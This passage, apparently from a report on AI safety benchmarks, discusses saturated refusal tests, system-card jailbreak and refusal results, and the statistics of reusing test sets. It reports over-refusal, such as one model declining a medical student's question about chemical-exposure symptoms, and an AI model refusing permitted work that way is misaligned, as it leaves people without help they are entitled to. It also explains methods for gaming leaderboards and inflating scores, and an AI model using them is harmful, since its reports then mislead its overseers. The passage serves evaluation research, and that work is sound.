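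HarmBench is also marked "yes", but for a different test from the one Mazeika and colleagues designed. They used 16 attack methods to disguise the harmful requests, whereas HELM Safety, the Stanford leaderboard that supplied the data, sends 400 of the requests to each model directly. The "yes" therefore applies only to plain requests, not to how the same models respond to jailbreaks.

Only one of the 81 models in that entry had the same result on every item, so the evaluator counted at least one response from each of the other 80 as unsafe. Some of those responses may be false positives. Even a perfect score would not rule out failures, because by the 3 ÷ *n* rule, zero failures in 400 requests is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.75%.

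The lab gives the same mark to three more sets with results for 81 models. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 blunt requests about severe harms, and Anthropic Red Team has 995 prompts from people who were trying to provoke harmful answers. XSTest has 450 prompts and mainly tests whether a model refuses harmless requests because they sound dangerous. But a mark of no can mean very little when few models have been tested. AdvPrompter, a set of 50 attack prompts, is marked no, but its results come from one small model, Vicuna-7B, with and without a defence.

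These scores are not independent evidence. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues studied eight safety benchmarks across 192 models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, and warn that such benchmarks duplicate one another and correlate heavily. Several of the saturated benchmarks may therefore measure much the same thing.

Item response theory helps to explain why easy items stop being useful. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, each AI model has one ability value and each item has one difficulty value, and the chance *p* of a safe response depends only on the difference between them. The information that an item gives about a model's ability is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for an item that the model passes half the time and about 0.01 for one that it passes 99% of the time, so it takes roughly 25 of the easier items to give as much information as one of the harder ones. A developer can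 therefore respond to saturation with many more items or with harder ones.

### Standard and harder sets in system cards

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described their standard refusal sets as saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that recent models were close to perfect on the standard set, which "no longer provides a useful signal of incremental changes" in safety. OpenAI planned to stop publishing results on it and to rely on Production Benchmarks, a set of conversations that resemble real use but are more difficult. Most of these conversations run over several turns, unlike those in the standard set.

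The new set was harder. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.724 on threatening hate speech, meaning that about 28% of its responses broke the company's policy. GPT-5's faster version did significantly worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o, in that category and in one covering sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation failures and judged them to be of low severity, so the difference between the models was real but perhaps not very dangerous.

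GPT-5 already scored close to the maximum on OpenAI's test of known jailbreaks. OpenAI inserted the jailbreaks into harmful requests from its standard set, a method it names after StrongREJECT, and graded the responses against its own policies. The figures below are the shares of responses not graded unsafe.

| Type of request | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5 (thinking version) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 98.5% | 99.5% |
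| Violence | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Sexual content | 99.1% | 99.5% |

OpenAI describes the two models as generally on par, and no score differs by more than one point. The failure rates look less similar, falling from 0.8% to 0.1% on violent requests. The table does not give the number of prompts, so it is unclear whether this is a real improvement. With 1,000 prompts, failures would fall from eight to one, which would be some evidence of improvement. With 200, they would fall from about two to none, which could easily be luck.

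By 2026 OpenAI had made the harder set its main one. In the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI explains that it built the set from cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) keeps the set and has a separate section for representative prompts. The separate section is useful because, as OpenAI cautions in the same card, error rates on the harder set are not representative of average traffic.

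Choosing items in this way can make new models look safer than they are compared with old ones. Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 100 of 10,000 requests, and 50 of those requests are the same for both. On a test made from the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails every time and the new one half the time, although they are equally safe overall. Drawing items from several models' failures and rerunning the old model both reduce this effect. Rerunning helps because some of the old model's failures were probably due to chance. A reader of a system card cannot tell how much of the effect remains.

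Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) calls the standard single-message tests saturated, though still useful for catching clear regressions during training. Anthropic ran the standard set of 6,000 handwritten prompts in seven languages. It also generated a harder, experimental set in English, with 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless prompts, 5,000 of each for every one of 14 policy areas. It made the harmful requests less explicit and gave the harmless ones elaborate justifications or an academic framing.

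Across all seven languages, Opus 4.6 gave harmless responses to 99.64% of the harmful requests in the standard set, against 99.18% in the harder one. But the harder set was only in English, so the standard results in English make a fairer comparison:

| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, standard set | Same, harder set | Harmless requests refused, standard set | Same, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
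| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.11% | 99.18% | 0.37% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.48% | 99.28% | 0.22% | 0.83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.60% | 98.40% | 0.04% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.00% | 98.62% | 0.04% | 6.01% |

Models scored about the same on the harder set of harmful requests as on the standard set. Opus 4.6 did slightly better on the harder set, and no other model lost more than 0.4 points. Anthropic also found only marginal differences. The comparison is imperfect because the standard set included requests about high-yield explosives and the harder set did not.

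The results were much clearer for harmless requests, where the harder set reversed the models' order. On the standard set, Sonnet 4.5 almost never refused, and the two Opus models refused more often. On the harder set, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.5% of requests, about two hundred times the rate for Opus 4.6. It tended to treat a detailed backstory as an attempt to create false legitimacy. In one example, it declined to tell a self-described medical student about the symptoms of chemical exposure, while Opus 4.6 answered.

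The harder set also shows that a benchmark can have enough prompts to separate models statistically, and so appear unsaturated, without being informative. Opus 4.5's lead of 0.1 points over Opus 4.6 on harmful requests was statistically significant because of the number of prompts, but Anthropic found no meaningful difference in safety when it examined the responses.

### What developers' own reports leave open

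Scores from different companies are not comparable, because Anthropic's harmless response rate and OpenAI's share of responses not found unsafe are based on different prompts and policies. A company's scores for the same model can also differ between system cards. Anthropic says its results for older models changed because it added prompts and languages, and OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models, which may differ from the versions it launched.

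The evaluator's mistakes also limit how much a score near the ceiling can show. Opus 4.6 failed on 0.82% of the harder harmful requests, or about 570 responses each time Anthropic ran the 70,000 prompts. If the evaluator wrongly flagged 0.8% of harmless responses, those errors would account for nearly all of the failures. A much higher rate of false positives would have pushed the measured failure rate above 0.82%, so a very high score limits how many false positives there could be, but not how many harmful responses the evaluator missed. The margins of error Anthropic reports, such as ±0.04 points, cover sampling error but not the evaluator's mistakes.

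When a company keeps its test prompts private, outsiders can't check the labels or rerun the tests. They also can't see which sets the company tried and left out, or whether a harder set is hard in the ways that attackers would exploit. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and from people hired or invited to attack the model. This is evidence of progress on the requests OpenAI chose, but it doesn't show how often a new attack would succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that in its alignment tests "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

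If a company retires an old set and stops publishing its standard scores, readers also lose the longest-running comparison between its models, and the published results might not show that a new model has become worse at refusing plain requests. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark. For refusal tests, a developer could keep running the saturated set to check for regressions and publish its result beside the harder set's, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

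## The theory of reusing a test set

Adaptive overfitting to a reused test set is a central problem in adaptive data analysis, the branch of statistics that studies analyses in which each new question depends on the answers to earlier ones. Results from this field show how far a score can differ from true accuracy, depending on the number of items, the number of submissions and the feedback each submission gets. The problem arises even if the items stay secret, because the scores contain information about the items.

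### Why a test set is fair only once

A test set gives a fair estimate for an evaluator that its developers finished before anyone drew the items. Nothing in the evaluator depends on which items came up, so on average its score equals its true accuracy. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, start from a standard formula for this case, based on Hoeffding's inequality. If *k* evaluators are all complete before the draw, the chance that any of their scores on *n* items is off by more than *ε* is limited:

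chance ≤ 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

For 95% confidence that every score is within five points of the true accuracy, a test needs about 740 items for one evaluator, 1,660 for 100 and 2,580 for 10,000. The requirement grows with the logarithm of the number of evaluators, so each tenfold increase adds only about 460 items.

Picking the best of many scores can still mislead. Suppose a team builds 400 versions of an evaluator, each 97% accurate with independent errors, and tests them all on the same 300 items. The highest-scoring version will probably make at most two mistakes and score above 99%. The formula accounts for this luck because it covers all 400 scores at once.

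The formula no longer applies when the team looks at one score before building the next version. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that changing a model in response to its score makes the model depend on the test data, and the usual guarantee assumes that it does not. A score on 300 items can take 301 values, and a developer might build a different second version for each. After ten submissions there are more than 10²⁴ possible histories. To guarantee the scores in whichever history occurs, the formula would have to cover every version in all of them. The number of items required grows with the logarithm of the number of versions, and therefore in proportion to *k*.

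### Scoring 82% by guessing

An example shows that the danger is real and not just a weakness of the proof. Suppose the host of a leaderboard keeps 300 yes/no labels secret and reports the exact score of every submission. A competitor who knows nothing about the items submits sets of random labels, which score about 50% each, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If a set scores below 50%, the competitor reverses all its labels, which turns a score of 48% into 52%. After this step the sets score 52.3% on average.

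The competitor then labels each item by a majority vote of all the labellings. Their errors mostly cancel out, while their small advantages add up. For *k* labellings of *n* items:

score of the vote ≈ Φ(√(2*k* ÷ (π*n*)))

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below *x* standard deviations above the mean. The vote scores about 68% on the test set with 100 submissions, 82% with 400, and 92% with 900. Its accuracy on fresh items is still 50%, because the votes on those items are random. If 400 evaluators had all been finished before the test items were drawn, then by Hoeffding's inequality every score would have been within 13 points of the true accuracy, with 95% confidence. The score of the vote based on 400 submissions is off by 32 points.

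Blum and Hardt's version of this attack discards the labellings that score below half instead of reversing them, so it needs twice as many submissions for the same result. They simulated it with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score under the rules of Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. The attack badly inflated the public score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to 50%. Rounding the scores does not help much, because the attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is almost six points on 300 items.

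Near the ceiling, the same method needs fewer submissions. Suppose two evaluators each get 291 of 300 items right and make their mistakes on different items. They disagree on only 18 items, so a developer only has to work out which evaluator is right on those 18 to get a perfect score. The developer can submit mixtures that take each verdict at random from one evaluator or the other, then combine the mixtures by the same kind of vote. About 25 submissions would raise the score from 97% to 98.9%, and 100 would raise it to about 99.8%, while accuracy on fresh items would stay at 97%.

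Competitors have done something similar on a real leaderboard. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes exploiting the reported scores to get a perfect score in the first stage of a medical imaging competition. The entry ranked fourth out of 848, though that stage was mostly for information.

An analyst can also overfit this way without meaning to cheat. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst who had 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out test examples, and 10,000 variables that might predict a yes/no label. The labels were coin tosses, so no classifier could beat 50% on new data except by luck. The analyst kept only variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, which looks like a sensible precaution, and combined the 500 that correlated most strongly with it in the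 training set. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the held-out examples, which were no longer a fair test because the analyst had used them to choose the variables.

### Noisy answers and the reusable holdout

One defence is to add random noise to every score. If the noise in the guessing example has a standard deviation of five points, the competitor often picks the wrong labellings to reverse, so the average advantage of each labelling halves. The vote then needs 400 submissions to reach 68%, instead of 100.

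Noise also changes how large the test has to be. With exact scores, each labelling's advantage is proportional to 1/√*n*, and the advantage of a vote of *k* labellings is proportional to √(*k*/*n*). Keeping the vote's advantage constant therefore requires *n* to grow in proportion to *k*. If the noise has a fixed size and is much larger than the chance differences between scores, each labelling's advantage is proportional to 1/*n* and the vote's is proportional to √*k*/*n*, so *n* only has to grow in proportion to √*k*. In that case, a hundred times as many submissions require ten times as many test items.

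Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) proved in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* that independent noise gives this √*k* rate, apart from logarithmic factors, whatever strategy the analyst uses. Their proof relies on differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal records under which changing any one record barely alters the probability of any output. If no single test item has much effect on the reported scores, a developer cannot learn enough about individual items to fit a system to them. Under common assumptions in cryptography, other researchers have shown that no efficient method can accurately answer many more than *n*² adaptive questions, so the √*k* rate is about the best that a practical method can offer if it has to answer every question.

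The reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues presented in 2015 saves on information by answering fully only when something has gone wrong. The host keeps a test set, called the holdout, and the developer has a separate training set from the same source. For each system that the developer submits, the host's program works as follows:

1. It compares the system's scores on the training set and the holdout.
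2. If they differ by less than a threshold, such as four points, it returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold, so a developer cannot find the exact holdout score by testing systems on either side of the threshold. The number of questions can be exponentially large in *n*, provided that the number of questions that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than *n*².

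In the simulation with random labels, this method stopped the analyst from overfitting to the holdout. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the variables weakly predictive, the analyst still found a good classifier. But their theorem is far too loose to use for choosing the size of an ordinary test. For 100 questions, a maximum error of five points and a budget of one, it requires more than five million holdout items. The simulation used 10,000, with settings that the theorem does not cover.

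### The Ladder

A leaderboard can release less information, because its main purpose is to show the best score so far. Blum and Hardt based the Ladder on this idea. The host sets a margin and records the best score. If a new submission beats the record by more than the margin, the host publishes its score, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the competitor sees the old record again and learns only that the new submission was not clearly better.

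This greatly reduces the number of possible histories. With a margin of five points, the record can rise only about 20 times, however many submissions arrive. A list of which submissions raised the record, with their new scores, is enough to reconstruct all the feedback. By Blum and Hardt's count, that list takes about 330 bits for 400 submissions and 475 bits for 40,000. Listing every submission's exact score on a 300-item test would take about 3,300 and 330,000 bits, respectively.

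Each extra bit doubles the number of versions the developer might have built. Hoeffding's inequality can cover twice as many versions with a fixed number of extra test items, about 140 for a five-point error. The Ladder's list grows only with log *k*, so the required test size does too. The Ladder does not need a test that grows with √*k* because it does not have to score every submission accurately.

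The Ladder again performs much better in simulations than it is guaranteed to. By the same count, guaranteeing that the published record stays within ten points of the truth takes about 46,000 items for 400 submissions and about 67,000 items for 40,000 submissions. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce when picking the best of the attack's random labellings. Only about six of 400 random labellings would set a new record, so the competitor has very few useful votes to combine.

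Blum and Hardt also gave a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. It publishes a score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the item-by-item difference. Take the two evaluators from earlier that got 291 and 294 of 300 responses right. If they have no mistakes in common, the standard error is 1.3 points, so the Ladder would withhold the one-point improvement. If all of the second evaluator's mistakes are among the first's, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and the Ladder would publish it. The test is lenient, with a significance level of roughly 15%. It also relies on a normal approximation that works poorly when errors are rare, as they are near the ceiling.

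Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rerun 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality and got nearly the same ranking as the original, with no statistically significant differences. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) later added noise to the method, so that its worst-case error shrinks at a rate of 1/*n*^(0.4) instead of 1/*n*^(1/3), where *n* is the number of test items. Halving the error then takes about 5.7 times as many items instead of eight times as many.

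The protection weakens if one competitor has several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed can grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Teams that share their results could presumably cause the same problem.

Most leaderboards do not use the Ladder, but Blum and Hardt point out that researchers are in effect simulating it if they check only whether a new system scores well above the previous best. This could help explain why *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little evidence of substantial overfitting in over a hundred Kaggle competitions.

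### How several criteria bring back the cost

The argument for the Ladder assumes that everyone agrees on what "best" means. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that score each model on several criteria and let users choose how to weight them. The host reports only the best score so far under the requested weighting.

Suppose a leaderboard receives three models in turn. They fail on 1%, 4% and 9% of harmful requests about fraud, and on 9%, 4% and 1% of those about weapons. With equal weights, their average failure rates are 5%, 4% and 5%. A Ladder with a margin of half a percentage point would publish the first two results and withhold the third. But a user who cares only about weapons requests would rank the third model first. If the leaderboard supports both rankings, all three submissions produce new feedback.

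Allouah and Duchi proved that the number of models that can each take a clear lead under some weighting can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test size still needs to grow only with log *k*. Once the number of criteria is of order log *k*, there can be enough rankings for every submission to lead one. The Ladder then withholds almost nothing, and the test size must again grow with √*k*. This holds even if the host names the approximate winner under each weighting without giving its score.

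In one simulation with 2,000 test items and 4,096 submissions, 36 criteria were enough to expose every random predictor's chance advantage. With those criteria, the 90th-percentile error across runs was more than four times as large as with a single ranking.

The choice of weightings matters a great deal. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, each criterion has a single record, which can rise only a limited number of times. With ten criteria and a margin of five points, there can be at most 200 clear improvements after the first submission. Under this restriction, the √*k* dependence returns only when the number of criteria is comparable to *k*.

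Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, they chose two real models with different strengths and built thousands of routers, programs that send each prompt to one model or the other at random. They submitted the routers to the leaderboard and used the feedback to choose which to combine in a final majority vote. This attack resembles the mixture of two evaluators above, except that Allouah and Duchi couldn't see most of the scores.

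They compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard reported a router's average only when that average set a new record. With several scores, the leaderboard reported the router's result on every task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attacker could make 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. They ran each attack 250 times, with a different split between reused and held-out items each time.

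| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused items | Score gap, several scores | Score gap, single score | False winners, several scores | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 points | 3.86 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 points | 7.22 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 points | 2.00 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 points | 3.48 points | 100% | 61% |
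| Average | | | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95% | 49% |

The score gap is the largest difference during the attack between the best published average and the best average on held-out items. The table gives the 90th percentile, so one trial in ten had a larger gap. A false winner is a final router that ranked first against the real models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones. No final router ranked first on the held-out items.

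HELM Lite shows most clearly why the extra scores help the attacker. An average of nearly 13,000 of the random routers received feedback when the leaderboard reported several scores, compared with almost none when it reported a single score. The gaps also include sampling error, which probably explains much of the 7.22-point gap on LiveBench, where the reused set had only 204 items.

These were deliberate attacks with far more submissions than most developers would make. Allouah and Duchi present them as proof of a vulnerability and leave open how often it affects ordinary development. To find out, researchers would have to trace which comparisons influenced later models and then check whether the gains hold on fresh data.

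### Safety leaderboards with many categories

None of these experiments used a safety leaderboard, so applying the results to one is an inference, but the structure is similar. A leaderboard with ten types of hazard and five types of attack could publish 50 scores for each system, and users have good reasons to weight them differently, depending on whether they run, say, a children's app or a chemistry service.

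Reporting scores for small categories makes the leak worse. Suppose a leaderboard for evaluators has 300 secret labels and reports one exact overall score. A developer could submit a first guess and then change one label at a time to see whether the score rises or falls, which reveals every label after 300 submissions. If the leaderboard instead reports an exact score for each of 50 six-item categories, the developer can change one label in every category at once and learn all 300 labels in six submissions.

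Other features of safety tests reduce the risk. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that scores on different safety benchmarks correlate heavily. If scores on the categories within a leaderboard also correlate, the same few systems will lead under most weightings, leaving fewer clear improvements to report. Scores near the ceiling have a similar effect, because systems that all score between 98% and 100% can't beat one another by a large margin.

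The risk also depends on what developers submit. Changing an evaluator's thresholds or instructions takes few resources, so a team could easily test thousands of versions. Training thousands of versions of a target model would take far more, although its developer could still vary the system prompt or an added filter. The developer of a target model would be selecting defences that happen to work on the hidden prompts. Guessing labels at random would not help, because the desired result is already known.

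A host could reduce the leak by publishing category scores less often or only after a clear improvement. Allouah and Duchi tested the second option on HELM Capabilities. When they required an improvement of more than half a point, false winners fell to 67% of trials with several scores and 8% with a single score. Larger margins reduced false winners further but hid some real improvements. On a safety leaderboard, publishing only improvements would also hide cases where a new version handled a particular hazard worse than the previous one.

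## Fresh test sets and what they show about past reuse

Reusing a test set can, in the worst case, make its scores worthless. Researchers can check whether this has happened by scoring existing systems on new items from the same source. If developers have overfitted to the old items, the systems they tuned most should do worse on the new ones than their old scores would predict. The largest checks of this kind, on image classifiers and Kaggle competitions, found far less overfitting than is theoretically possible.

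### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are sets of labelled photographs used to compare image classifiers. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as frog and truck, and ImageNet has 1,000. By 2018, researchers had used both for almost a decade. That year, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*) built a new CIFAR-10 test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took about 2,000 unused images from the same larger collection and matched the mix of search keywords within each class, so that the new airplane class, for example, would also contain many stealth bombers. One researcher picked candidates and another removed the doubtful ones. They ran no classifiers on the images until the set was complete, so no model's mistakes could influence the selection.

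Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) then did the same for ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, with 10,000 new photographs from the image-hosting site Flickr. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, as these examples show:

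| Test | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 93.0% | 6 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

### Lower scores and lost rankings

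Recht and colleagues split the fall in a model's score into three parts:

old score − new score = adaptive overfitting + difference in difficulty + sampling error

With test sets this large, sampling error is only about one point. The other two parts cannot be separated for a single model, but they should affect a series of models differently. Harder photographs lower every model's score, while adaptive overfitting should lower the newest models' scores most, because their developers had the most earlier results to react to.

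Suppose three successive models score 90%, 93% and 96% on the old test. If they score 82%, 85% and 88% on the new one, the old scores were too high as estimates of accuracy on the new images, but the gains carried over. If they score 88%, 88% and 87%, the later gains appeared only on the old test, the pattern expected from adaptive overfitting.

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old test came with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. If the gains had come from overfitting to the old test, they would have been smaller on the new images.

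A harder test spreads out scores that were near the ceiling, so the better models' smaller losses do not mean that they were unusually robust to the new images. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a statistical model that, like the Rasch model, gives each image a difficulty and each classifier a skill. It predicts that old and new accuracies will fall on a straight line once each is converted to Φ⁻¹(accuracy), the point on a normal curve with that share of the distribution below it. The seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary table lose between 2.9 and 12.5 points of accuracy, but on this scale they all fall by between 0.42 and 0.48, as one would expect if the new images were harder by about the same amount for every model.

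If two safety evaluators scored 99% and 97%, a drop of 0.45 on this scale would lower their scores to about 97.0% and 92.4%. The gap would grow from 2 points to 4.6, so a slightly harder test can distinguish systems that a saturated test cannot.

Recht and colleagues also showed how easily a test's difficulty can change. They asked at least ten crowd workers whether each candidate photograph showed the intended class, then built three correctly labeled ImageNet test sets from the same pool and ran the same models on each. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on the set that best matched how often workers had selected the original photographs. It fell by 3.2 points on photographs that at least 70% of workers had selected, and rose by 2.1 points on the most frequently selected ones.

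Even the closest match was biased, because ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often people would select a photograph. If most of the new candidates are poorer than the original photographs, many of those that seem to match will have had lucky votes. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) measured the selection rates again, corrected for the bias, and estimated that only 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained. Adaptive overfitting could account for some of that remainder, as could other differences between the sets.

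Stable rankings do not rule out every kind of overfitting. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse could inflate all the scores by about the same amount without changing their order. Such inflation hardly matters to someone choosing between classifiers, but it matters more to a company that wants to know whether its evaluator really catches 97% of harmful responses.

A changed ranking does not prove overfitting, because models with nearly equal scores will swap places by chance. The evidence would be stronger if the most heavily tuned systems' scores dropped more than the others' on the fresh test set, and the difference was larger than sampling error can explain.

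### Kaggle's hidden scores

Kaggle competitions avoid the problem of matching difficulty. Kaggle normally splits a competition's test set at random into a public part, whose scores competitors see during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. If a public score is higher than the private one, the gap is therefore due to either overfitting or chance.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares scores on the public and private parts of the test set in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most of the 34 that used plain accuracy, the average difference was within two percentage points and was about as likely to be negative as positive. Five had larger gaps, but each had a flaw in its data. One did not split its test set properly at random, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. In the other three, the public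 or private part was small, with 90, 100 and 209 items.

The busiest contest received 35,247 submissions and had about 249,000 public items. A speech-recognition contest is a harder test of the theory because it had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, yet its top tenth of submissions scored about a point higher on the private part than on the public part. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth scored about a point lower on the private part. In statistical tests, public and private scores differed more often than chance alone would explain, especially among top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred, but typically by less than one point.

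This study is the strongest evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm, because it covers many kinds of data and the public and private parts of each test set usually come from the same source. Most of the evidence comes from large test sets, though, and the study suggests 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Competitors also knew that the private part would decide the winner, which gave them a reason not to optimize for the public score. Developers who report results on a static test set usually don't have that incentive.

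### Why reuse has done so little harm

One explanation is that models make similar mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% expected from independent errors. A test set that happens to suit one model will therefore suit most of the others, so each additional model adds little to the chance of a misleading result. If developers finish their models before seeing any scores, this similarity allows about four times as many models to share a test with the same guarantee on the accuracy of their scores.

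Another explanation is the number of classes. If a label can only be yes or no, learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer, whereas with 1,000 classes a wrong guess still leaves 999 possibilities. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proves that in the worst case, the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of classes.

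They also tried to overfit to ImageNet deliberately. Their best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 submissions. It used a good model to narrow each image to its two most likely labels, which made the problem effectively binary. By the formula for combining random guesses, 5,000 submissions would gain about 10 points on a yes/no test of the same size, though starting from 50% instead of about 75%.

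Researchers may also protect a benchmark by reacting only to clear gains, as the Ladder does. This works less well on small tests. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting on them. These explanations are compatible, and the image experiments give little reason to prefer any one.

### Tuning on the test set on purpose

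Before training a model, developers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as how large a step the model takes after each batch of examples. They are supposed to compare settings on a separate validation set and save the test set for the end. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measures the effect of using the test set instead.

Fregonara and colleagues tested eight model designs on each of five benchmarks. For each design on each benchmark, they made 30 runs with different random splits of the data, and in each run they trained models with 30 random combinations of settings, for a total of 36,000 models. From each group of 30, they picked the model with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. The average gain below is the average difference between the two models' test scores.

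| Benchmark | Examples available | Classes | Average gain from test tuning | Designs that overtake a rival if only they tune on the test | Designs that overtake a rival if all do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 10 | 0.1 points | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 9,594 | 2 | 0.6 points | 4 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 4,076 | 2 | 1.3 points | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| MNIST-1D (digit shapes) | 4,000 | 10 | 1.1 points | 3 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
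| RTE (logical inference) | 2,767 | 2 | 1.8 points | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Rankings barely changed when every design was tuned on the test set. The only changes were one swap on MRPC and one on CoLA, each between neighbours whose scores differed by far less than the normal variation from run to run. The best design stayed first on all five benchmarks. But when only one design was tuned on the test set, it overtook its rivals in 18 of 40 cases. A ranking can therefore remain useful if every design was tuned on the test set to the same extent, but not if only some were.

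Fregonara and colleagues also tested the selected CIFAR-10 models on the new images from Recht and colleagues. On these images, the models tuned on the original test set did not outperform the others by more than normal variation, so their earlier small gain had been adaptive overfitting.

The experiment is a mild version of reuse, because random search does not use one result to choose the next setting. A developer who studies the errors and adjusts the model could overfit more. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overfitting in about 40% of ordinary hyperparameter searches.

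### New arithmetic problems for language models

Contamination is a much greater risk for language models, which learn from text collected across the internet, than it was for image classifiers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested for contamination in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* by commissioning 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, to match the popular GSM8K benchmark.

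People wrote all the new problems without help from a language model. When other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five, they were right 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Volunteers solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes. Two language models that predated GSM8K, and so couldn't have trained on it, did about equally well on both sets.

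Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The drops were concentrated in certain model families, notably Phi and Mistral, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. By contrast, every model scored lower on the new image test sets, and their ranking stayed the same. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K text also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorised it. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that scores alone cannot distinguish memorisation from imperfect matching of the two problem sets. The checks with people and older models make a large mismatch unlikely but can't rule out a small one.

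GSM1k is no longer fresh because its problems are now public in Scale AI's *gsm1k* dataset. Scale AI introduced the set on its *Math* leaderboard as a less contaminated alternative to GSM8K, and that leaderboard has been labeled "deprecated" since January 2025. Researchers still use GSM1k to check smaller models. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), one family of models scored 2 to 7 points lower on it than on GSM8K.

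Contamination can also raise scores without changing the order of models. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared 47 public models on original and reworded items from four benchmarks. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect serious cheating, since one model that researchers had deliberately trained on the GSM8K test fell 17 places when the wording changed. However, the 47 models are mostly from the generation of Llama 2 and 3, and rewording doesn't show how a model would handle an entirely new problem.

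### Which protections safety evaluators share

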